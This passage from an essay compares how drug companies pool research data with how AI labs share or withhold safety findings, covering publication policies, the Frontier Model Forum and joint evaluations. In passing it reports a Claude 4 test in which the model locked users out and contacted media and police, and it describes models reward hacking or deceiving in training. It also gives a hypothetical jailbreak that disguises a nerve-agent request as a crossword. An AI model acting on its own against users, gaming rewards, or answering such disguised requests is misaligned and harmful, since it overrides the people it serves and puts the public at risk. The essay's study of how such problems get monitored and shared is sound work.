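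Several companies and institutions used the same tactic when they set up the SNP Consortium in 1999. A SNP (single nucleotide polymorphism) is a place where one letter of DNA differs between people. Researchers use SNPs as markers because if people with a disease often share one, a gene involved in the disease may lie nearby.

The consortium planned to find 300,000 markers in two years. It had published 1.4 million by the end of 2001 and eventually reached 1.8 million, according to *Openness as infrastructure*. The members spent more than $50 million, or about $28 a marker, and most of the money came from companies. The total was less than half the value of SmithKline Beecham's deal for exclusive access.

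Each company had some reason to let others pay, since it could use the markers without paying. But the members lost little by helping competitors, because a marker is many years away from a product. They also avoided buying licences from whoever patented the markers first. The exchange didn't depend on lasting goodwill, because no member could take the markers back once they were public.

The Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC) has applied the idea to proteins since 2003. It works out their three-dimensional shapes, which chemists use to design molecules that fit them, and takes out no patents. It also gives away research materials, including chemical probes, which are molecules that block a protein so that researchers can see what the protein does. *Open Access Target Validation Is a More Efficient Way* reports that the SGC has distributed thousands of samples of its inhibitors with hardly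 any paperwork or cost.

By 2013 the SGC, working from six universities with scientists at nine drug companies, had produced 1,195 protein structures and 98 antibodies, according to *Reflections on the Future of Pharmaceutical Public-Private Partnerships*. These totals don't show how many medicines came from this work. But the SGC is still running after more than 20 years and now leads a new project with Pfizer, so some companies evidently think it is worth supporting.

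Sponsors can suggest which proteins the SGC should study, and a suggestion can reveal a company's plans. If a competitor learned that Pfizer wanted the structure of an obscure protein, it might guess that Pfizer was working on a drug for it. A neutral organisation can prevent this by merging every sponsor's suggestions into one confidential list and publishing only finished structures. Readers then learn which proteins the organisation has studied but not who suggested them, which becomes harder to guess as the number of sponsors grows.

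AI labs could use such a list to commission safety tests. A lab that publicly requests a test for an unusual failure more or less admits to having seen that failure. If several labs sent their requests to an independent testing body, it could publish the tests without revealing which lab had the problem.

### Pooling animal tests through a trusted intermediary

Companies rarely publish animal studies of failed drugs. Journals have little interest in routine toxicology, and a company may still be working on related molecules that it doesn't want competitors to know about. As a result, one company can spend years on a type of molecule that another has already found to be toxic.

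The eTOX project tried to prevent some of this waste. It began in January 2010 with funding from the Innovative Medicines Initiative, a partnership between the European Union and the drug industry, and had a budget of €18.7 million over seven years. *Value of shared preclinical safety studies* (Briggs, Barber and colleagues, 2014) lists 13 drug companies among its participants, including AstraZeneca, Bayer, GlaxoSmithKline, Novartis, Pfizer and Sanofi. The other 17 participants were academic institutions and small firms.

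The companies needed somebody to hold the data who would not profit from it. They chose Lhasa Limited, a British charity with long experience of handling confidential chemical data, as what they called an "honest broker". Each company sorted its data into classes with different rules:

- All participants could use non-confidential shared data, but could not pass it on to outsiders.
- Only the owner and Lhasa could see confidential shared data. Anyone who wanted to build a model with it had to sign a secrecy agreement with the owner.
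- In-house data stayed with its owner, who could use it to check whether the project's models worked.

The database also contained public data, which outsiders could see.

A company could also share a study while hiding the molecule's chemical structure. Other members would still see the dose, the animals and the damage. The version of the database that members received in April 2014 covered 1,214 drugs and drug candidates, and owners had hidden the structures of 477 of them (39%).

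Preparing the data took a lot of work. Most reports were on paper or in scanned files. Company lawyers had to clear each one, and people then extracted the results by hand. The reports used many different names for the same organ or injury, so a team matched them to a common vocabulary. By April 2014 the team had matched 98% of the terms for organs, but only 67% of those for damage seen under a microscope. By then the companies had donated data from 3,970 reports.

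Members were already using the database to compare new drug candidates with molecules that other companies had tested. The database also let Briggs and colleagues study patterns across companies. Of the 1,200 compounds with microscope results, 61% had caused damage that the original researchers attributed to the treatment, most often in the liver. Because liver damage was so common, Briggs and colleagues tested which blood measurements were signs of it by counting how often blood changes and liver damage occurred together or separately. A good warning sign would let companies monitor the liver without killing the animal, and would also be useful in human trials.

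Gaps in the data limited what anyone could predict from it. Most studies were in rats that had swallowed the drug, and most lasted no more than four weeks, so they offered little help with harm that appears after months of treatment. The hidden structures were another limit, because a model can't learn which chemical features are dangerous from compounds whose structures it doesn't have. Data on those compounds can still help to show whether a blood test predicts liver damage.

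Outsiders could also request data. *The eTOX Data-Sharing Project to Advance in Silico Drug-Induced Toxicity Prediction* describes how an access officer first checked whether the data was confidential, and the project then reviewed the scientific case for releasing it.

Drug companies kept sharing after eTOX. A successor, eTRANSAFE, built on its legal and technical groundwork (*eTRANSAFE*) and shared more than 10,000 studies. According to *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models*, eTRANSAFE's members also looked into sharing the raw toxicity data that companies use to build their own prediction models, which is closer to what gives a company its competitive advantage. Both projects had public support, so it is hard to know how much the companies would have shared entirely at their own expense.

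Among the drug projects, eTOX most resembles an exchange of safety findings between AI labs, since a toxicology report is a warning about something that went wrong. Labs could give a trusted intermediary their records of models that cheated or deceived people during training, and the intermediary could remove details of the model and the training method. Other labs could then learn which early signs tend to come before misbehaviour. But as with the hidden molecules, they would learn much less about its causes, which may lie in the details that labs want to keep private.

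### MELLODDY trains across ten companies

Data about molecules still in development was too sensitive to share even with an honest broker. MELLODDY, which ran from 2019 to 2022 with funding from the same European initiative, let ten drug companies train a model together without handing that data to anyone. The ten included Amgen, AstraZeneca, Bayer, GSK and Novartis. Academics and technology companies such as Nvidia also took part.

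The technique is federated learning. Each company trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends only the changes in the model's parameters to a central server. The server averages the changes and sends back an improved model, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose one parameter starts at 0.50. Company A has 3,000 measurements, and training on them moves the parameter to 0.56. Company B has 1,000, which move it to 0.52. If the server weights each company's value by its number of measurements, the new value is (3 × 0.56 + 1 × 0.52) / 4 = 0.55. Both companies continue training from 0.55, and neither has seen the other's measurements.

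Secrecy also made it harder to test the model fairly. If a molecule in one company's test set is nearly identical to one that another company used for training, the model will look better than it is. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that the companies could not check for this by comparing all their molecules with one another, because they considered even a resemblance between their molecules and a competitor's to be sensitive information.

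The model learned from more than 2.6 billion measurements on over 21 million compounds. The gains were small for so much data. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a review, reports them as a share of the remaining distance to a perfect score:

relative improvement = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

In predicting whether a molecule would be active, the improvement was 4% of the gap to a perfect score, so a company whose own model scored 0.70 would have risen to about 0.712. In predicting how active the molecule would be, the improvement was 2%. A more useful gain was a median increase of 12% in the number of molecules for which the models could make confident predictions.

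All ten companies gained something, but Andrew Buchanan, formerly of AstraZeneca, told Amsen that those contributing a lot of data got little out, and less than the small contributors did. This makes sense because a company with a huge collection already has a good model. It is a problem for any pool, since the largest contributors have the most reason to leave. Indonesia similarly stopped sending virus samples when others stood to earn most of the money.

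Ola Engkvist, an AstraZeneca chemist who worked on MELLODDY, called it an experiment to understand the technology. The project ended in 2022, but some of its members have since joined other exchanges. Amgen, for example, is one of five companies in FAITE, a pilot that trains models on data about antibodies and similar drugs.

Eli Lilly's TuneLab, which opened in September 2025, deals with the fairness problem by choosing its partners. Small biotechnology companies can use Lilly's prediction models for free if they let Lilly train the models on their data. These companies are less of a threat to Lilly than another drug giant would be. Lilly interviews applicants about the quality of their science, and by April 2026 it had accepted about 50 of more than 600. TuneLab opened with 18 models, trained on data that Lilly values at $1 billion, according to *药企的私有数据，正在成为AI药物研发最强燃料* (2026), an article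 on the Chinese news site NetEase.

### A shared model that every member uses to compete

The AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network brings large rivals together. Its nine members want a model that predicts how a drug molecule sits in its target protein, which would help them all design better drugs. The public archive of protein structures holds more than 240,000 entries, but only about 10,600 contain an approved or experimental drug, according to *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* by Apheris, the Berlin company that runs the network's software. In a Nature article quoted by Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold*, John Karanicolas of the drug company AbbVie said his company's internal data was exactly what the archive lacked.

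AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson started the first project, and Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda joined in October 2025. The companies began with OpenFold3, which academics built as an open reproduction of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that drug companies have been funding such models to avoid depending on Google. Merck had a similar motive for publishing gene fragments 30 years earlier.

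The five companies trained OpenFold3 on 20,167 private structures for close to a month, each using 16 high-end chips. After every ten training steps, each company sent an update of about two gigabytes to be averaged with the others. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* explains that each round started only after the slowest company had finished the previous one, so that a company with faster computers would not have more influence on the model.

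The companies tested the model on 1,056 private structures that they had kept out of training. Each company picked projects that were unlikely to overlap with its partners' data. The first score in the table is the share of cases in which the model correctly predicted the details of the contact between drug and protein. The second is the share in which it placed the drug within two ångströms (0.2 millionths of a millimetre) of its true position.

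| Model | Accurate contact | Correct position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenFold3 before the project | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Boltz-2, the best public model tested | 40.9% | 36.5% |
| OpenFold3 after joint training | 52.1% | 46.8% |

Leading public models place more than 75% of molecules correctly on a standard public test, so their much lower scores here suggest that such tests overstate their accuracy. The gain seems to come from the private data. NetEase reports that a version trained on newer public structures alone did clearly worse, and so did every version trained on a single company's data. Attempts to recover training data from the finished model found no usable leak. The companies have not yet tested the model on public benchmarks or compared it with the newest competitors, so its rank in the field is unknown.

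These gains are much larger than MELLODDY's, and the rules protect those who paid for them. Only companies that took part in a project receive its model, and they own the trained weights. Like IMEC's contracts with chip makers, the network's contracts separate what a company brought from what the group produced. Amsen wrote in April 2026 that the work would improve the public version of OpenFold3 for everyone. This doesn't fit the ownership rule, and Nature had reported no plans to release the model beyond the members. Outsiders did get a fix for a fault that Apheris had found in Nvidia's open-source software for federated training.

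The exchange has continued with a second project, AISB Bind, in which AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson have joined AstraZeneca to predict how tightly a molecule binds to its target. They will train a model on structures, measurements of binding strength and results from screening large numbers of molecules. With this project, the network does more of the work of choosing a product.

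Rival drug companies can share partly because prediction helps with only a small part of the long process of developing a drug. Edwards thought AI might cut the first year of drug development to six months. Each company would still have to find its own molecule, patent it and spend years testing it. Frontier AI labs are less protected, because a rival can put a better training method into its next model within months.

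Some companies are also paying for new data that everyone can use. The SGC and Pfizer lead Ligand-AI, which is measuring how proteins interact with billions of small molecules and will publish the results. OpenBind, a British government project, aims within five years to publish more than 500,000 structures of proteins with molecules attached, and released its first data in August 2026. Engkvist, whose company takes part in both Ligand-AI and AISB Bind, suggested that producing public data together might be better than developing ever more complex federated learning. Companies can choose molecules for such a project that they are willing to publish, so they don't have to reveal existing secrets.

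### Do companies share only what they no longer value?

There is some reason to suspect that companies give these pools their less valuable data. In eTOX, each company chose which reports to donate and could hide the molecules it still cared about. About two thirds of the studies shorter than 20 days either did not fully follow official laboratory quality standards or lacked information on whether they did. But 77% of the studies lasting 20 to 35 days did follow them, and companies typically rely on studies of this length before first giving a drug to people.

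Drug companies are often unwilling to share even compounds that have failed, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, which suggests that they still see value in them. Another company may value the data on those compounds more than the owner does. A model trained only on successful molecules will be poor at recognising bad ones, and Amsen reports that AI tools for drug design need more data from negative experiments. In von Hippel's terms, once a company abandons a molecule, the extra profit from keeping its data exclusive (ΔR) may fall close to zero while the data remains useful to everyone, which makes it ideal to trade.

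The AISB results are better evidence against the suspicion. Apheris says that the structures came from active drug programmes. It has an interest in saying so, but in tests the joint model also beat anything a company could train on its own data, which would be unlikely if the partners had contributed only junk.

The five companies may not have contributed their best data. NetEase cites an industry estimate that drug companies together may hold more private structures than the public archive, which would mean over 240,000. The five used about 20,000. They probably excluded many for reasons such as poor quality or the wrong format, but they could also have left out their most promising projects. The partners can't inspect each other's data to find out, because it never leaves its owner.

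AI labs could run the same kind of test on a shared monitor for reward hacking. Each lab would train the monitor on its own records of cheating and set some aside for testing. If the shared monitor caught no more cheating than the lab's own monitor, the lab would know that its partners' records had added little and could leave. The labs would first have to agree on a common format for the records, which NetEase describes as the hardest part of the drug companies' project. A lab could still leave out its most embarrassing cases without the others noticing.

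## What AI labs publish and what they hold back

AI labs announce what safety research they intend to publish, and anyone can count the papers that come out, but only people inside a lab know what else it has found. Drug companies that train a model together similarly can't check what their partners have left out.

### Publication policies since 2018

OpenAI set out its publishing policy in its 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles. It published most of its research at the time, but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. It expected the same concerns to make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important. It also promised to encourage other AI developers to adopt safety research.

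In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, data and training method, citing both "the competitive landscape" and safety. Its Charter, published five years earlier, had not given competition as a reason for publishing less. OpenAI planned to give more details to outsiders who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

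OpenAI described GPT-4's limitations and safety properties, in line with its Charter. But the training details it withheld included those of RLHF, which is an alignment method. Only a year earlier, it had published the formulas it used to train InstructGPT with RLHF.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into three kinds:

- Capabilities research makes models better at tasks in general. Anthropic generally does not publish it, because it does not want to speed up AI progress.
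- "Alignment capabilities" research develops ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless, such as RLHF and Constitutional AI. Anthropic acknowledges that these methods are often economically valuable.
- "Alignment science" tests whether models are really aligned and how well the training methods work. It includes interpretability.

Anthropic says it has regularly released safety research, but it does not promise to publish everything in the second and third groups. The groups overlap. Anthropic counts work on better reinforcement learning algorithms as capabilities research and work on more reliable models as alignment research. A fix for reward hacking could count as both, so the company could publish or withhold it without breaking its policy.

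In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research in order to protect its lead. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers now needed several approvals and that some papers had to wait six months. This delay applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI. A safety method that also improved Gemini could plausibly count as strategic.

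Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian startup Iris.ai, told The Next Web that the decision marked the end of an era of openness. She doubted that DeepMind would now release something as important as AlphaFold so readily. But an embargo is much better for other researchers than permanent secrecy. In the invented example from the first section, a six-month delay made it worthwhile for a lab to share its fix. A delay does more harm if the paper warns about a danger in models that people already use.

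In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI later urged frontier labs to share safety research, what they learn about new risks, and ways to reduce racing between them. The company compared this to the development of building codes and fire standards. It did not commit to publishing any particular kind of finding.

In *Our principles*, published in April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he expected periods when the company would have to work with governments and other AI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further (Altman, 2026). He promised to be open about changes to the company's principles but did not commit to publishing research. OpenAI's 2018 Charter was still on its website in June 2026, so the company had not openly abandoned its earlier position.

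### What people at the labs describe

*On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from five people who have worked at OpenAI and two at Anthropic. Four of the seven are anonymous, and some of what they describe may be out of date. Their accounts are good evidence that labs leave some safety research unpublished, but poor evidence of how much.

Two of the OpenAI accounts seem to conflict. Calvin French-Owen wrote in July 2025 that many people at the company worked on safety but most of their work went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said OpenAI published most of its research relevant to existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future.

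Both could be right, because they were describing different work. French-Owen mostly saw people working on practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm, biological weapons and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. Much of this work goes straight into products, and a lot of it is probably engineering that would not make a strong paper.

Gao also warned that others at OpenAI might feel less free to publish. Steven Adler, a former employee, met resistance on several projects that drew attention to existential risk. A former policy researcher said that getting approval had become harder over the years, especially for papers that described a problem without offering a solution. But a former member of the technical staff said that the Superalignment team, which OpenAI later disbanded, had mostly been free to publish.

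The same person said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". This sounds like the trading of know-how that von Hippel found among steelmakers. Such informal sharing probably works best for labs whose staff live near one another, and according to the essay, it probably doesn't reach labs in China.

A prominent member of Anthropic's technical staff said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. More recently, a lead researcher there said staff were "generally very free to publish things" but weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. Both were describing their own employer, and neither said how often Anthropic had accepted a large commercial loss to publish.

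### What the paper counts show

Companies publish a substantial amount of safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Of 1,272 papers from AI companies, 255 (20%) were about safety and reliability, compared with 438 of 3,140 academic papers (14%).

The companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment or testing and evaluation, and both areas had been growing quickly. Few papers dealt with risks that appear after a model's release, and research on agent safety was absent. The same analysis found that Google DeepMind had the largest decline in generative AI papers of the institutions on its chart, excluding Meta. The chart ends in 2024, so DeepMind was apparently publishing less before the press reported its embargo.

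The ranking of labs by safety papers depends on how one credits joint work. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found at least one author from Google DeepMind on 107 safety papers, from OpenAI on 74 and from Anthropic on 51. But Google DeepMind led only 42 of those. MATS, a fellowship programme that trains safety researchers, led 48, more than any lab.

Lab staff often mentor outside researchers or join their projects. This work contributes to public research, but it need not reveal anything about how their employers train models. The number of papers with a lab author is therefore a poor measure of how much internal work a lab releases.

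Company blogs are even harder to compare. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) collected 59 OpenAI posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 Google DeepMind papers from 2023 onwards. A language model classified them as safety research or not based on their titles. Titles can mislead. "Let's Verify Step by Step", for example, doesn't mention alignment, though its researchers saw process supervision as an alignment method. A blog post may also report a year's work or a minor result.

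### Crash data as a competitive asset

Some of the clearest evidence that companies withhold safety knowledge for commercial reasons comes from self-driving cars. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed 12 people from 12 organisations in 2023 about records of crashes and near-crashes. Half came from the traditional car industry and half from organisations that specialise in autonomous driving. The researchers then grouped the results into themes.

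All the interviewees saw benefits in sharing data, and one complained that autonomous cars in the San Francisco Bay Area "just collect the same data over and over". They thought companies could overcome the usual privacy and storage obstacles, since most already blurred people's faces. Sandhaus and colleagues suspected that privacy was sometimes an excuse.

The interviewees were more worried that the data would reveal how their companies worked. A competitor might learn four things from it:

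- What the company treats as dangerous. One team searched for people lying on the ground, because a cyclist or motorcyclist often ends up there after a serious collision.
- How its sensors and models work, including prototypes that it has not released.
- Where its vehicles fail, and how its engineers are trying to fix them.
- Who might be legally responsible for an incident.

Finding the dangerous moments in large amounts of ordinary driving data is also expensive. One company employed 600 to 700 people to label data. An interviewee called data "the new gold" because the first company to solve a problem with it would reach the market first.

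Many interviewees believed their company was ahead in some part of this work. "Everybody thinks they have a unique competitive advantage," one said. In von Hippel's terms, companies may be overestimating ΔR, the extra profit from keeping know-how to themselves. If so, they are turning down exchanges that would make both sides better off.

Governments require some crash reports, but these contain little detail and companies rarely add to them. Several interviewees were more willing to share data with universities, which would improve a company's reputation without exposing much to competitors. Sandhaus and colleagues also suggest building a common simulator of dangerous road situations, which would let companies share a situation without revealing how their cars handle it. AI labs could similarly publish a scenario in which their model misbehaved while keeping the training fix private.

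A study of 12 people can't show how common these attitudes are. The interviewees, whom the researchers found through professional contacts, may have been unusually willing to talk, and all of them gave a Western view. Three had academic affiliations. The study also records what people said about sharing, but not what their companies did when somebody asked for data.

Companies probably have a stronger commercial motive to withhold safety research on self-driving cars than most AI safety research. A self-driving car company has to show that its cars are safe before putting them on the road, so safety knowledge is a large part of the product. AI labs can usually release a model without such proof.

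### Weighing the reasons for silence

Commercial value is likely to matter most for safety research that also prevents everyday failures. In the comments on *On closed-door AI safety research*, a reader argued that business customers would pay for a reliable model, but not for a slightly lower risk of human extinction. Everyone benefits from that lower risk, whichever lab a customer chooses. The essay's author replied that the two kinds of safety often overlap. A model that secretly used computing power for its own purposes would be a warning sign of catastrophic risk and would also cost the customer money.

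If the reader's argument is right, we would expect labs to have little commercial reason to hide research that bears only on extreme risks, which fits Gao's account of OpenAI. We would also expect them to guard their fixes for reward hacking closely, yet Alibaba, Xiaomi and Anthropic all published methods for dealing with it. They may have kept better methods to themselves, but the ones they published were still useful to competitors.

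A lab that fears speeding up the field would keep many of the same secrets as a lab that wants to protect its profits. A decision that goes against a lab's commercial interest can help distinguish the two motives. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company began to release Claude only after the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed. Anthropic gave up a chance to launch before ChatGPT, which is evidence that its stated concern about the pace of AI was sincere, at least in that period.

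Google DeepMind's six-month embargo seems more commercially motivated, because it can protect a product launch but only briefly delays any effect on the rest of the field.

Labs may also hold back research to avoid embarrassment, which has less to do with what a competitor could learn. A lab worried only about its technical lead should freely share a warning that its own model misbehaves, but its press office may not want that warning in the news. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind had held back work in which Google's own models performed worse, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Embarrassment can't explain withholding the work on OpenAI's models, though a wish to avoid a public fight might.

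Labs have some reason to fear bad publicity. Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude 4 that, in certain tests, the model locked users out of systems or emailed the media and the police about the users' wrongdoing. Anthropic called such cases "concerning extremes", but one commenter on the essay thought it had presented the behaviour as a desirable feature. Another thought the press had punished Anthropic for its openness.

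Hiding a safety problem can cost a company far more than disclosing it. *On closed-door AI safety research* gives the example of General Motors, which knew that a faulty ignition switch could shut off a car's engine and disable its airbags but didn't recall the cars for about ten years. The company paid $625 million in compensation for 399 claims, 124 of them for deaths. Knowing about the fault would have done little to help another carmaker build a better car.

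A lab may also keep quiet about a safety method it considers too expensive to use, since publishing it would invite critics to ask why the lab hasn't adopted it. Sharing findings privately with other labs can reduce the embarrassment, because a lab can warn its competitors without attracting press coverage.

Most unpublished projects probably stay unpublished because of the time and effort it takes to write them up. That doesn't explain why a lab would withhold a major finding, which would easily justify a few weeks of writing. Labs could release more of their routine engineering work as short research notes that are less polished than full papers.

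The researcher Alex Turner has warned that models may learn to misbehave by training on text that predicts or describes AI misbehaviour. He suggests that developers filter such text out of their training data, and does not think researchers should stop sharing their views.

### Looking for research that nobody has published

The number that matters is the share of finished safety projects that a lab publishes:

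share published = projects published / projects finished.

Outsiders can estimate how many projects a lab publishes, but not how many it finishes. Suppose a lab finishes 60 projects in one year and publishes 45 of them. The next year, with more staff and better AI tools, it finishes 200 and publishes 60. The share published has fallen from 75% to 30%, but outsiders see a third more papers and may conclude that the lab has become more open.

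When labs publish little on a topic, outsiders can't easily tell whether the labs have done little research on it or kept the results private. By March 2025, for example, companies had published very little on the safety of agents. Examining the models doesn't help outsiders much, because labs hide the models' reasoning traces and it is seldom possible to tell from a finished model which training methods a lab used.

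The most direct solution is to let outside auditors see a lab's internal safety research under a confidentiality agreement, as *On closed-door AI safety research* proposes. The auditors could publish only how many projects the lab had finished, published, delayed or withheld, and the main reasons why. They would need to read some of the withheld work, since a lab could describe a commercial secret as a safety risk.

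Labs could also register important safety tests before running them, as drug companies register clinical trials. A missing result would then be obvious. A public register might reveal a lab's plans to its competitors, so a neutral body could keep the entries confidential for a fixed time.

Outsiders can do some of this work without a lab's permission. Papers usually name the models tested, so they can measure the time between a model's release and a paper about it. If the typical gap for Google DeepMind grew by about six months when the embargo began, while other labs' gaps stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the embargo affected its papers. Comparing safety papers with other papers would show whether the delay applied to both. Asking staff at every lab the same questions in an anonymous survey would be a big improvement on seven personal accounts.

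The table lists observations that would help to separate the four main reasons for silence.

| Reason for silence | What the lab would mainly withhold | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial value | Methods that also improve products | The lab publishes once a competitor has the same method |
| Fear of speeding up the field | Methods that also improve products | The lab delays using the method in its own products too |
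| Embarrassment | Bad results about its own models | The lab rarely publishes a problem without a fix |
| Cost of writing up | Small engineering improvements | The lab explains them readily when somebody asks |

A lab can have several reasons for withholding the same paper. If a researcher needs several people's approval to publish, one may worry about competitors, another about the press and a third about misuse, and any of them may be able to block the paper. Auditors would therefore learn more from the reviewers' comments than from the single reason the lab gives.

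## Direct exchange between AI labs in 2025 and 2026

Outsiders can't tell how much safety research a lab leaves unpublished, and some of that work may still reach competitors privately. Since 2025 the leading American labs have exchanged warnings, tested each other's models and worked together against companies that copy those models. The table shows what the labs shared in each case and how useful it was to a competitor.

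| Exchange | What passed between the labs | Use to a competitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, from March 2025 | Warnings about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | Usually little |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's joint tests, 2025 | Results of safety tests on released models | Some, since a test can show where a product is weak |
| Work against distillation, 2026 | Signs that somebody is copying a model | It helps each lab protect its own models |
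| Safety talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, 2026 | Not public | Unknown |
| Cryptography announcement, December 2026 | A joint warning to the public, with the methods withheld | Little |

There is no public sign that any lab used these exchanges to give a rival a training method.

### Warnings through the Frontier Model Forum

Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names six companies that take part: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anything they share must belong to one of three categories:

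- Vulnerabilities are flaws that let somebody get past a model's safeguards or corrupt the model, for example with a jailbreak or poisoned training data.
- Threats include people who may try to break into a model or manipulate it, and the methods they use.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

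Suppose one member finds that its model will explain how to make a nerve agent if the user disguises the request as a crossword puzzle, and it tells the other members. A second company finds the same weakness in its own model, generates thousands of similar puzzles with safe answers, and trains the model on them. This makes the second company's model safer without the first company revealing anything about how it trains its own model.

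The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, designing safety tests, preparing for incidents and training a model to close a known safety gap. A member can't easily check whether its competitors keep to the list. This matters little when the shared information is a jailbreak, which doesn't help rivals build a better product, but a warning about a dangerous capability can reveal more. If a lab reports that its unreleased model can break into computer systems unaided, its rivals learn that such a model is possible and that the lab already has one.

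Alignment methods don't fit the three categories well. The Forum lists safety research as a permitted use of shared information, but not as a type of information to share. A lab could perhaps report that its model had learned to cheat on programming tests, since vulnerabilities include flaws that affect a model's "intended functionality". But the Forum's examples of vulnerabilities are attacks and other attempts to get past safeguards, and it doesn't mention training methods that would stop a model from cheating.

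The Forum says the narrow scope brings together the teams that work on a problem without overloading them with information they can't use. It also warns that companies will stop sharing if they fear it will put them at a competitive disadvantage. The agreement leaves out training methods, the kind of information most likely to cause that fear.

The Forum says information shared in the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It gives no examples or numbers, and it has an interest in reporting success because it is the members' own organisation. It could offer better evidence without naming any company, for instance by publishing how many warnings members sent and how many led another member to change something.

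The Forum also wants governments to keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory incident reports. It argues that companies will say less to one another if a private warning can trigger a legal duty to report. This is plausible, especially for near misses, which are easier to admit to another company's engineers than to a regulator. But officials might then be unaware of a danger that six companies already know about.

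The Forum hopes to bring in other frontier companies, share some information with governments, and distribute safety tools as well as warnings. Sharing tools would be a bigger commercial step than sharing warnings, since labs could also use the tools in training. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that neither SpaceXAI nor any startup is currently a member. Alibaba and Xiaomi aren't members either, but they published their defences against reward hacking, so Forum members can use them.

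### Tests on released models

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint model evaluation, which they described as the first of its kind. Felstead (2026) notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that it focused on models the companies had already released. In such exercises, another lab's tests may catch problems that the developer's own tests miss.

The labs kept the commercial risk low by choosing released models, which the public could already use. But this meant customers could already run into any problem the tests found. Testing a model before its release would give the developer time to fix problems first, but it would also show a competitor what the new product could do, perhaps weeks before the launch.

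Felstead suggests the labs may have avoided unreleased models because they feared attention from competition regulators. Ordinary commercial caution would explain the choice equally well. The aerospace engineers von Hippel studied stopped trading know-how when a big contract was coming up, and a launch puts labs in a similar position. Testing by a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute avoids both problems.

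### Working together against copying

*OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (Bloomberg Law, April 2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models by distillation. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the work.

Each lab sees only what happens on its own service, and the same developer may be copying models from several labs at once. OpenAI linked July's extraction campaign to the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Just Security, the White House official Michael Kratsios has accused the same company of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model.

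Drawing on work by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Just Security lists information that could help labs recognise such a campaign: account details, the networks that requests come from, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Two labs that use the same formula can compare hashes to find out whether they received identical prompts, without showing each other what customers wrote. If hundreds of new accounts sent both labs the same 10,000 difficult maths questions, the labs would have good reason to investigate.

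The labs can also present this as safety work, since copies may lack the original's safeguards. But they have a strong commercial reason to cooperate. A lab can help a competitor block copying without sharing anything that would improve the competitor's next model, and both keep their advantage over the copier. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a sponsor of an October bill on the subject called it "incredibly expensive" for American companies to stay ahead. The exchange is therefore poor evidence that labs will share a finding when doing so reduces their lead.

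Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told Congress that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped cut the lead to between four and six months. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the gap between closed and open-weight models on cyber abilities narrowed from six to ten months in 2025 to four to seven in mid-2026. Neither estimate shows how much of the change came from distillation. Chinese labs also develop effective methods of their own, as DeepSeek did with R1.

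Cooperation has been limited even on distillation. Meserole testified that antitrust law had made members cautious about discussing how to identify it, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

### Why competition law worries the labs

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between companies "in restraint of trade". Price fixing and a few other kinds of agreement are always illegal. Courts judge the rest by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm.

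A lab's lawyers may advise against a project even if it would survive a legal challenge, because the benefits go largely to the public while the lab would bear the cost of an investigation. Sharing a jailbreak would be fairly easy to defend, but Felstead gives two examples that would be much harder to defend.

One is a coordinated pause. A lab whose model fails a safety threshold would tell its competitors, and all of them would stop developing that type of model until they had adequate protections. Felstead thinks this could be the most useful safety measure available. The pause would also be an agreement between competitors to limit what they produce, which is one of the things the Sherman Act was meant to prevent.

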